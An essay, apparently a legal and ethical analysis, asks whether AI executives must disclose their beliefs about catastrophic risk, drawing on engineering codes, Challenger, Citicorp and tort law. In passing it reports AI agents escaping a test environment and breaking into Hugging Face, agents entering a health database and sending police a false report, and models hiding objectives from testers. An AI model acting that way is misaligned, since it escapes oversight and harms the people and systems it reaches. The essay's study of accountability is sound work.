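People speak more freely about their fears if they trust that nobody will quote them. If a safety researcher privately tells her chief executive that she has lost confidence in the tests, and he repeats it to a newspaper, she and everyone else will be more careful about what they tell him. He will then know less about the danger, which makes everyone less safe. He may also have signed agreements to protect partners' information, and he owes loyalty to a company whose employees depend on it.

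These are good reasons to keep the researcher's name, her exact words and a partner's data out of a public statement, but not to withhold the executive's own conclusion. He can say that he trusts the tests less than he did a year ago without revealing whose remark changed his mind. Unlike a junior employee, he can also usually get the company's permission to speak, or give it himself.

Loyalty to the company is an even weaker excuse for silence when outsiders bear the risk. We admire people who keep their friends' secrets, but not when the secret is that the friends are digging pits in a public path. A company could expect people to approve of a published rule that protects individual employees' confidences, but not of one that has managers hide their belief that the company might harm the public.

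### Retaliation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence that speaking out can hurt a company. But the dispute was about limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an executive can safely talk about catastrophic risk.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on February 26 Amodei publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Within hours,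 Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

The courts disagreed about why the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful throughout, and that nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about contract language and telling him "we are very close here".

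On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The two rulings are compatible because the statute before the D.C. Circuit defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

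Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

If Lin is right, a nervous executive could conclude that disagreeing with the government is safe in private but dangerous in public. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told her court that the punishment would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic got into trouble for refusing a customer's terms, and its warnings did it no harm. Neither court found that the government had punished anyone for estimating the chance of catastrophe. In September, with both cases unresolved,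 Amodei was publicly urging world leaders to act on AI risk.

A real threat of this size can excuse much public silence. Reasonable people forgive those who keep quiet under threat, though they would want to know about the threat. The excuse is weaker for someone who is helping to create the danger he is silent about, because he has to accept sacrifices that a bystander could refuse. The threat also gives him no reason to keep quiet with people the government can't punish him for telling, such as his own board.

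### Lawsuits

A company that admits to a danger gives plaintiffs much more to quote in court than a rival that says nothing. Anthropic has warned investors that others may use its statements against it in litigation, and the nonprofits that sued frontier developers in November 2026 relied partly on executives' warnings. Companies can reasonably object that if courts penalise candour, lawyers will advise against it and the public will know less.

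Fear of lawsuits does little to justify an individual executive's silence. The company and its shareholders bear the cost of a lawsuit, while everyone else is harmed by not knowing about the danger. A reasonable public would find it a very poor defence that executives hid a danger to avoid being sued. Silence may not protect the company either, since plaintiffs can demand internal emails, and a reassuring public statement looks far worse than a consistent warning if those emails show that executives were alarmed.

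Fear of litigation justifies care in how executives disclose their beliefs. An executive can decline to improvise a probability of catastrophe on a podcast and publish a considered statement later. Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of speaking honestly. Many American states already keep a doctor's expressions of sympathy out of malpractice trials, so that doctors can talk to grieving families. Lawmakers' power to go further and force executives to speak depends partly on the executives' constitutional right not to.

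### Telling regulators in confidence

An executive who takes several of these worries seriously could tell the government what he believes and ask it to keep the details private. He could explain the virology to people with security clearances. He wouldn't frighten anyone unnecessarily, and a closed briefing would do little to promote his company. Officials, unlike the public, can also order tests or restrictions.

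Anthropic has already used this channel. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the company briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before releasing it to anyone outside. The briefings took place in spring 2026, around the time Anthropic was suing the government. The officials learned about the model's abilities but not necessarily what Amodei expects over the next ten years, though nothing prevents an executive from telling them that too.

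Regulators need this sort of candour because they can't easily find things out for themselves. ABC News reported that government lawyers at a July hearing described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like a piece of hardware. This also makes private briefings hard to check, because an official who depends on the company to understand the technology may not notice what its chief executive left out.

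A confidential briefing also does little for consent or democracy. People can't object to a risk that only a few officials have heard about, and voters can't punish those officials for ignoring a warning they don't know about. The government may be the company's customer, or may want the technology too badly to slow it down. Briefing U.S. officials does nothing for people in Lagos or Jakarta, who would die in the same catastrophe. It also offers little protection against retaliation by the government itself.

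The worst outcome would be for an executive to brief officials frankly, tell everyone else that things are fine, and later cite the briefing as proof of his honesty. He could avoid this by announcing that the briefing took place and publishing its main conclusion, with only the hazardous details removed. He could also permit the officials to say so if his public statements didn't match what he had told them.

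## Engineering ethics codes and whether they bind executives

Engineers have long had written rules about when to report a danger to someone other than their employer. If these rules applied to AI executives, they would settle some questions that ordinary morality leaves vague, such as whom to tell and what has to happen first. Few if any AI executives have to follow the rules, but the rules are still a useful record of what people in a dangerous trade expect of each other.

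### What engineers promise to report

Three societies have the most relevant codes. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. The IEEE began as a society for electrical and radio engineers and now covers much of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose code is ACM (2018), is the main society for computer scientists.

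NSPE members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Their duty to report is narrower and arises when somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. It arguably doesn't cover an engineer whose employer never asked for her opinion, because nobody has overruled her.

IEEE members must disclose factors that "might endanger the public", even if no disagreement has arisen, and the word "might" sets a low threshold. But the rule doesn't specify a recipient, so an executive could claim to have complied by telling only his board or only a newspaper.

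| Code | What triggers the duty | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Someone overrules the engineer's judgment and life or property is in danger | The employer or client, and "such other authority as may be appropriate" |
| IEEE | "Factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | Nobody named |
| ACM | "Any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | "Appropriate parties"; outsiders if leaders do nothing |

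ACM also warns that careless reporting can do harm, so members should look into a risk before they report it. It tells them to evaluate systems thoroughly and to take "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. A frontier developer that followed this last rule would have to reassess its systems' risks often.

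None of the codes mentions probabilities. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but has found no specific fault in any model. The IEEE rule seems to cover the reasons for his estimate, such as models getting better at hiding their objectives, but much less clearly the estimate itself.

The rules on honesty suit an AI executive better. They forbid half-truths as well as lies. NSPE's members must avoid statements "omitting a material fact" and must include all relevant information in their reports and testimony.

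Confidentiality doesn't excuse silence about a danger to the public. In one case, an engineer learned of safety violations at a client's building but told no outsider because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. NSPE's ethics board decided that he had acted unethically. NSPE later repeated that public safety takes precedence and criticised engineers who "went along" with a client's wishes. Those cases, though, involved identifiable hazards that an inspector could examine.

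### Who has to follow them

Membership in professional societies such as ACM is voluntary. ACM addresses its code to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which includes Sam Altman, but someone who never joined has not agreed to follow it.

Members don't risk much either. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, the heaviest penalty was expulsion, which would probably matter little to someone who runs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If a complaint went to a hearing before the full Council, a penalty required the votes of three-quarters of all its members. The proceedings were confidential, and officials could decline any complaint, including one about a matter already in court.

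The societies can't do much for people who obey their codes, either. *Engineering Ethics* describes Salvador Castro, an engineer who discovered a serious design flaw in an infant incubator. The repair would have been cheap, but his employer refused to make it and fired him when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration. An IEEE society gave him an award and promised to file a brief in his lawsuit. Whistleblower statutes offer more protection where they apply.

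Every American state, however, licenses professional engineers, and many state boards impose a version of NSPE's rule about overruled judgment on them. Boards can revoke an engineer's licence, which can end a career. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structure.

Frontier developers mostly fall outside this system because many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does so in section 6747 of its Business and Professions Code. The exemption covers industrial companies, expressly including research and development companies, for everything except civil engineering. No state requires a general licence to write software. The national council of licensing boards introduced a software engineering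 exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it.

A code can still matter in a negligence case against someone who never signed it. American courts generally treat a departure from the customs of a trade as evidence, though not proof, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A plaintiff could call an expert to testify that ACM's code describes what careful computing professionals do. The defence would answer that a code nobody enforces describes what the profession admires rather than what its members do, and that "appropriate parties" gives a jury very little to measure anyone against. The defence's argument is good, so the codes would probably do little for a plaintiff unless the case was already strong.

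### Managers who direct engineers

The ACM code gives leaders (anyone with influence or managerial responsibility) a "heightened responsibility" to uphold it and requires them to set policies consistent with it. A chief executive who discouraged staff from reporting their fears would therefore violate the code even if he never misled anyone.

The NSPE code binds managers only if they are engineers. An engineer may not use a company as a "cloak" for unethical acts, and according to a note at the end of the code, "real persons" set a business's policies. An engineer who becomes chief executive therefore keeps all her duties. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist, and Altman left university without finishing a computer science degree. Neither is known to have held an engineer's licence.

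The rule about overruled judgment would apply awkwardly to a chief executive, even one who is a licensed engineer. It is meant to stop managers from burying an engineer's warning, and only a board can overrule a chief executive. The code has no procedure for a chief executive who fears a catastrophe but overrules his own technical judgment for commercial reasons and approves the next model.

### Challenger

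Robert Lund was in almost exactly this position in January 1986, as vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. The presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger later reconstructed what happened to his advice.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers spoke with NASA by telephone. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to keep hot gas in. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had the worst leakage. Lund recommended not launching below that temperature.

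NASA's managers on the call objected. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the link with cold was inconclusive, and one manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay but stopped when they saw it was useless. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

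Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. The commission found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it.

NSPE's rule closely fits the night before the Challenger launch, when managers overruled the engineers and lives were at stake. The engineers had told their employer, and NASA's middle managers had heard the original recommendation, but the warning never reached the officials who could have stopped the countdown. Those officials should have counted as "such other authority as may be appropriate" under the rule.

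Boisjoly could identify a particular part that could fail in a particular way, which a worried AI executive usually can't do. But he had no probability of failure. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". His opponents treated the gap in his evidence as a reason to go ahead. He complained afterwards that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

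NASA did have estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers'.

This is uncomfortable for a chief executive who is less worried than the company's safety staff. The executive may be right, but whoever makes the decision needs to hear both estimates. The Challenger case is weaker support for a duty to tell the public about a general unease. The engineers objected to a specific launch in cold weather, and a delay of a few days would have met their objection. An executive who fears systems that nobody has built yet can't propose such a simple remedy.

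### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977. The tower stands on tall columns at the middle of its sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978 a student's question led him to recheck how the tower would behave in diagonal winds, and he calculated that they would raise the load on some braces by 40%. He had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints between the braces, although his design called for welds, which are stronger.

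Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995) in The New Yorker. LeMessurier concluded that about once every 16 years, New York had a storm strong enough to bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the machine that steadied it. He considered keeping quiet, and also suicide, before he told the architect, the insurers, Citicorp's leaders and the city. Welders reinforced the joints at night for weeks while officials planned how to evacuate the neighbourhood. In early September a hurricane headed towards the coast but turned out to sea.

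The public heard almost none of this. Citicorp's press release mentioned some extra welding and said the engineers had assured the bank there was no danger. Then the city's newspapers went on strike and reporters stopped asking. Most of the people who had worked or slept near the tower that summer could not have learned the truth until Morgenstern reported it seventeen years later.

Engineering courses often present LeMessurier as a model. He deserves that for reporting the problem to the client and the authorities, even though nobody had overruled him and he expected it to ruin him. But NSPE's present code would not allow an engineer to issue a statement like the press release.

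The one decent defence of the secrecy was that a small group of people could repair the fault within weeks, and they all knew about it. An executive who estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe but can't identify a specific defect has no such repair to order. He doesn't know which few people could remove the danger, so he has a reason to tell more people.

LeMessurier may also have been wrong. About forty years later, researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology recalculated the wind loads and found diagonal winds less dangerous than he had believed. Still, hardly anyone would say that he should have kept quiet until he had a better estimate instead of acting on the best one he had.

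### Proposals for a licence

People have argued for decades about licensing software engineers (Schneier on Security, *Licensing AI Engineers*, 2024). The fullest proposal for AI comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers who fell short of mandatory technical and ethical standards could lose their livelihood. Sharma's earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), also proposes malpractice suits against individual engineers, and acknowledges that Congress or the states would first have to pass a law.

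Doctors' professional rules condemn withholding new medical knowledge from colleagues for personal gain. Sharma's plan would similarly require AI companies to share information about serious risks, and wouldn't let them use confidentiality as a pretext for withholding it. Companies would share this information within the profession, so the public would benefit only indirectly.

Sharma answers the objection that boards and executives decide what to build by comparing the situation to a hospital, whose managers may want to cut the budget but can't do it in a way that forces doctors to commit malpractice. The comparison works only if a profession agrees on what malpractice is. Surgeons agree on much of this, but AI researchers have no accepted method for making a superhuman system safe, so an engineer who refused an order would have little to cite in support. Sharma expects early standards to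 be crude and to forbid only the worst conduct. Such standards might still be enough to require honesty, since a rule against calling a system safe while privately believing otherwise doesn't depend on solving alignment.

The events of 2026 renewed interest in the idea. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, interviewed Sharma after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She had written about rogue AI as a long-term possibility and hadn't expected it so soon. She said a professional code would let engineers object to an order without resigning, but warned that it was "not a quick fix". In Britain, O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reported that Emma Logan of the chartered institute for IT had called for the industry to professionalise. Logan's main concern was assurance, the work of checking other people's AI systems.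 Four in five of the institute's members had said in a survey that they wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

Most of this would bind staff but not the chief executive. NSPE's position on AI goes further. It would hold people who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" systems with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of licensed engineers, and "oversee" could well include the chief executive. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Bengio, an AI pioneer, prefers to license frontier AI itself, as governments license nuclear power. A regulator could then make frank disclosure a condition of operating, without anyone having to decide whether a chief executive counts as an engineer.

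The companies themselves have so far agreed to a much milder set of principles. King Charles presented these principles, which were developed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and others, on December 4, 2026. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as a framework to foster a "human-centred approach", and the foundation has said they aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Executives have no licence that could be revoked if they ignored the principles.

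## Failure to warn in tort law

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets anyone injured by a company's carelessness sue it, whether or not its chief executive holds a professional licence. Judges in each state have made most of this law case by case, and have used it to require warnings about asbestos, power tools and violent patients. Tort law probably doesn't require an AI executive to announce a general belief that the technology could end in catastrophe. But if the executive has already stated that belief, plaintiffs can use the statement as evidence.

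### Negligence and product warnings

In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done.
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The plaintiff suffered real damage, such as an injury or a death in the family.

Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost very little compared with the lost cargo, and the court found a breach. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer couldn't excuse its failure to warn just by showing that its rivals hadn't warned anyone either.

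Sellers of products face additional rules. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes it "not reasonably safe". Section 10 covers dangers that come to light after the sale. A seller must then warn if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

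- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning.

An AI company can reach its customers far more easily than a toaster maker can, by putting a message on every user's screen. But product liability rules apply only to products a company has sold or distributed. Kierans and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. An outsider harmed by a system the company never released would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

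### Warning one person and warning everybody

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from a danger they didn't create. The most famous exception arose from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

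In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim or calling the police. The duty arose from the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

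Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to extend the duty to the public at large. The county had released a young offender to his mother's custody although it knew he had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within a day of his release, he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the mother, because the threat was to a "large amorphous public group". It doubted that general warnings would make parents much more careful, and it expected people to stop listening if officials issued one for every release.

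An AI developer's position is different because the developer helps create the danger. In California, people whose own conduct creates a risk usually owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably hurt, so a developer couldn't win just by saying it didn't know who would die. The *Thompson* court's doubts about general warnings are a bigger problem for plaintiffs, because a warning that AI might kill everyone is addressed to an amorphous group that includes all of humanity.

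*Tarasoff* is much more relevant when a user tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt someone. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it had no way of knowing about his plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

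### From a belief to a lawsuit

Suppose a chief executive privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. His company sells a chatbot around the world and never mentions the estimate. An AI system then causes a disaster that kills a million people, and some of their relatives sue for failure to warn.

The relatives would have to connect the executive's belief to a product. An executive can fear future systems without knowing of any flaw in the chatbot on sale, as Hubinger apparently does. In *Finn v. G. D. Searle* (1984), a drug case, the California Supreme Court worried that manufacturers would inundate doctors with warnings if every speculative report of a risk required one. The relatives would have a stronger case if they relied on the reasons behind the 20%. If the executive had seen this particular model help to design a pathogen, or hide what it was doing from its testers, he knew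 of a hazard in the ordinary sense. An incident that a statute required the company to report would be even stronger evidence.

A customer who is warned about a chatbot can stop using it, but people who never used it cannot protect themselves that way. California courts have let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), which concerned a car that swerved into oncoming traffic. The court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. That is a good argument for building safer cars, but a warning in the owner's manual would have done little for the people in the other car. Bystanders could use a warning about AI to press legislators to act. That possibility matters a great deal to the moral argument for disclosure, but it would be a novel argument in a product case, where courts usually ask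 whether the person warned could have avoided the danger herself.

The company would also argue that the public already knew about the danger. Sellers needn't warn about obvious or generally known dangers, and by late 2026 a developer could point to the 2023 statement on extinction, Amodei's interviews and Jacob Coxon's post. Two Texas cases about alcohol suggest where this defence might fail. In 1991 the state's supreme court held that distillers didn't have to warn drinkers about alcoholism, because the danger was common knowledge. But in 1988 a lower court had let a jury decide whether it was also common knowledge that drinking a lot of tequila quickly was dangerous, after a college student died that way. The relatives could likewise argue that people knew AI worried its makers but didn't know that this company had lost faith in its own safety tests.

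### Cheap warnings and weak causation

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is how bad the harm would be. If the precaution wouldn't remove the whole risk, P should be the amount by which it lowers the probability.

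Suppose a frank public warning would cost the company $100 million in lost sales and legal fees. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, which is a million deaths at $10 million each. Suppose also that the warning would barely help, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. The expected benefit is

$$(0.200 - 0.199) \times \$10 \text{ trillion} = \$10 \text{ billion},$$

a hundred times the cost, so under Hand's formula it would be careless not to warn.

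But the relatives also have to show that the silence caused the deaths, which normally means showing that a warning would more likely than not have prevented them. If a warning would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%, it would have prevented one catastrophe in 200, so the chance that it would have prevented the one that happened is 0.5%. The relatives need a chance above 50%, so they would have to show that a warning would have cut the risk from 20% to below 10%.

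Some states make causation easier to prove by presuming that a user would have followed an adequate warning. California courts have generally not adopted that presumption. It would help a plaintiff injured by a dangerous drill show that they would have stopped using it if warned, but it would not help prove that Congress would have passed a law.

No one could sue after human extinction, because the relatives and estates that bring wrongful death claims would not exist, and neither would the courts. Even a disaster that killed a million people would produce claims worth about ten times Anthropic's reported value of $965 billion. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

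### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals the same kind of danger, the court would award punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, on top of compensation for the accident. Punitive damages normally punish outrageous behaviour, but Weil would allow them even if nobody had acted maliciously.

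For example, suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion, which the company will never pay if the worst happens. The same weakness in the model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $50 million accident that leaves survivors to sue. To make the company bear the catastrophic risk in advance, the punitive damages would have to be

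$$\frac{\$1 \text{ billion}}{0.10} = \$10 \text{ billion}.$$

The company would face a one-in-ten chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger.

Courts would have trouble carrying out Weil's plan under present law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they are 200 times the compensation. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the plan would probably need new legislation there.

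The plan could also discourage candour. It requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and plaintiffs would start with the chief executive's own figure. If a court accepted a probability of 20% for this one model, the same calculation would produce punitive damages of $20 trillion. No company could pay that, so a sensible lawyer would advise the chief executive to stop giving estimates.

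Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests a different arrangement, modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents without proof of fault, but only up to a cap, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. Insurance matters partly because the most successful developers may be those who most underestimate the danger, and an insurer who thought the danger was greater would charge them higher premiums.

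California's Insurance Code requires an applicant to disclose the material facts he knows, but section 339 exempts his "own judgment" about them, even if the insurer asks. A chief executive applying for coverage would have to disclose an alarming test result but not his own estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, which an insurer would want to know.

### The chatbot cases

Plaintiffs have had more success with claims about narrower warnings. In autumn 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* calls the suit the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company.

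In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including failure to warn. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. Conway's ruling is encouraging for plaintiffs, but it only allowed the case to go ahead. No jury decided whether the company should have warned anyone or whether a warning would have saved the boy.

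Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. In their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, they claim failure to warn under both negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's instruction to refuse any discussion of self-harm with one to keep the conversation going, and that its executives knew the model's emotional features would endanger minors. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

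The Raines' claim fits the warning rules far better than a claim about human extinction would. They allege that particular features of a product already on sale endangered a particular group of users. Parents who received a warning could have taken the app away. McGuireWoods (2025) describes another suit with similar allegations that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to use it instead of human support.

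Failure-to-warn claims have another advantage over design claims. National Law Review notes that developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to find the defect. A plaintiff who alleges a missing warning needs to show that the company knew such answers were likely, but doesn't have to find the defect that caused them.

Many of the California cases are now proceeding together. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported late in the year that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

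### When an officer is personally liable

Chief executives are liable for wrongs they personally commit, direct or authorise, and sometimes for dangers they knew about and did nothing about, but not for everything their companies do wrong.

The leading California case on directors' personal liability is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). The plaintiff lived in a condominium complex with a crime problem. After a burglary she asked for better lighting and, when nothing happened, put up her own. The association's board ordered her to take it down. She switched it off, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors. It held that directors can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure someone and carelessly failed to act. The plaintiff must also show that a prudent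 person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

Under this test, an executive's state of mind matters a lot. The directors knew about a specific danger in a specific place, and they could have removed it by leaving one woman's lights alone. An executive with a 20% estimate and no specific fault to fix is harder to sue, but he becomes easier to sue if his staff bring him such a fault and he orders the launch anyway.

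The Raines make roughly that allegation about Altman, saying he knowingly sped up the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, and bypassed safety procedures to do it. In April 2026, an anonymous woman also sued him personally in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which includes a claim for negligent failure to warn. Florida's attorney general named him in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). These plaintiffs still have to prove what he knew and decided.

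### Warnings as evidence

Courts usually keep secondhand statements from juries, but they let a plaintiff quote the defendant's own words. A plaintiff can normally use a chief executive's statements against the company too, because the executive speaks for it. A developer whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at one in four would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen one. The executive's belief could also affect punitive damages, which California allows against a company if an officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded other people's safety.

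Foreseeability is only part of a case, however. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, quoted OpenAI's leaders in a 2025 suit that claimed failure to warn, among other things, and sought to keep the company's products out of the state until it adopted better safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii observed that OpenAI didn't appear to dispute that AI carries risks. She still dismissed the case, because Hunt's fears were speculative and shared by everyone else in Hawaii, and because banning OpenAI wouldn't have helped much while its rivals could carry on. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have been injured themselves or face an injury that is "certainly impending". She let Hunt try again, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported an amended complaint that October.

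A 25% chance of things going very badly is terrible odds for a civilisation, but it is a long way from "certainly impending".

### The nonprofits' suit

The most ambitious use of executives' warnings so far is a lawsuit filed in a California state court on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

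They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
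- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Platkin LLP's complaint, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, cites the executives' statements as evidence that the companies know about the danger. It quotes Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's admission to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As examples of harm that has already happened, it cites AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police.

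This lawsuit is a nuisance claim, which alleges that a company created a hazard. The company can therefore lose even if it warned everyone, and its warnings help to prove that it knew about the hazard.

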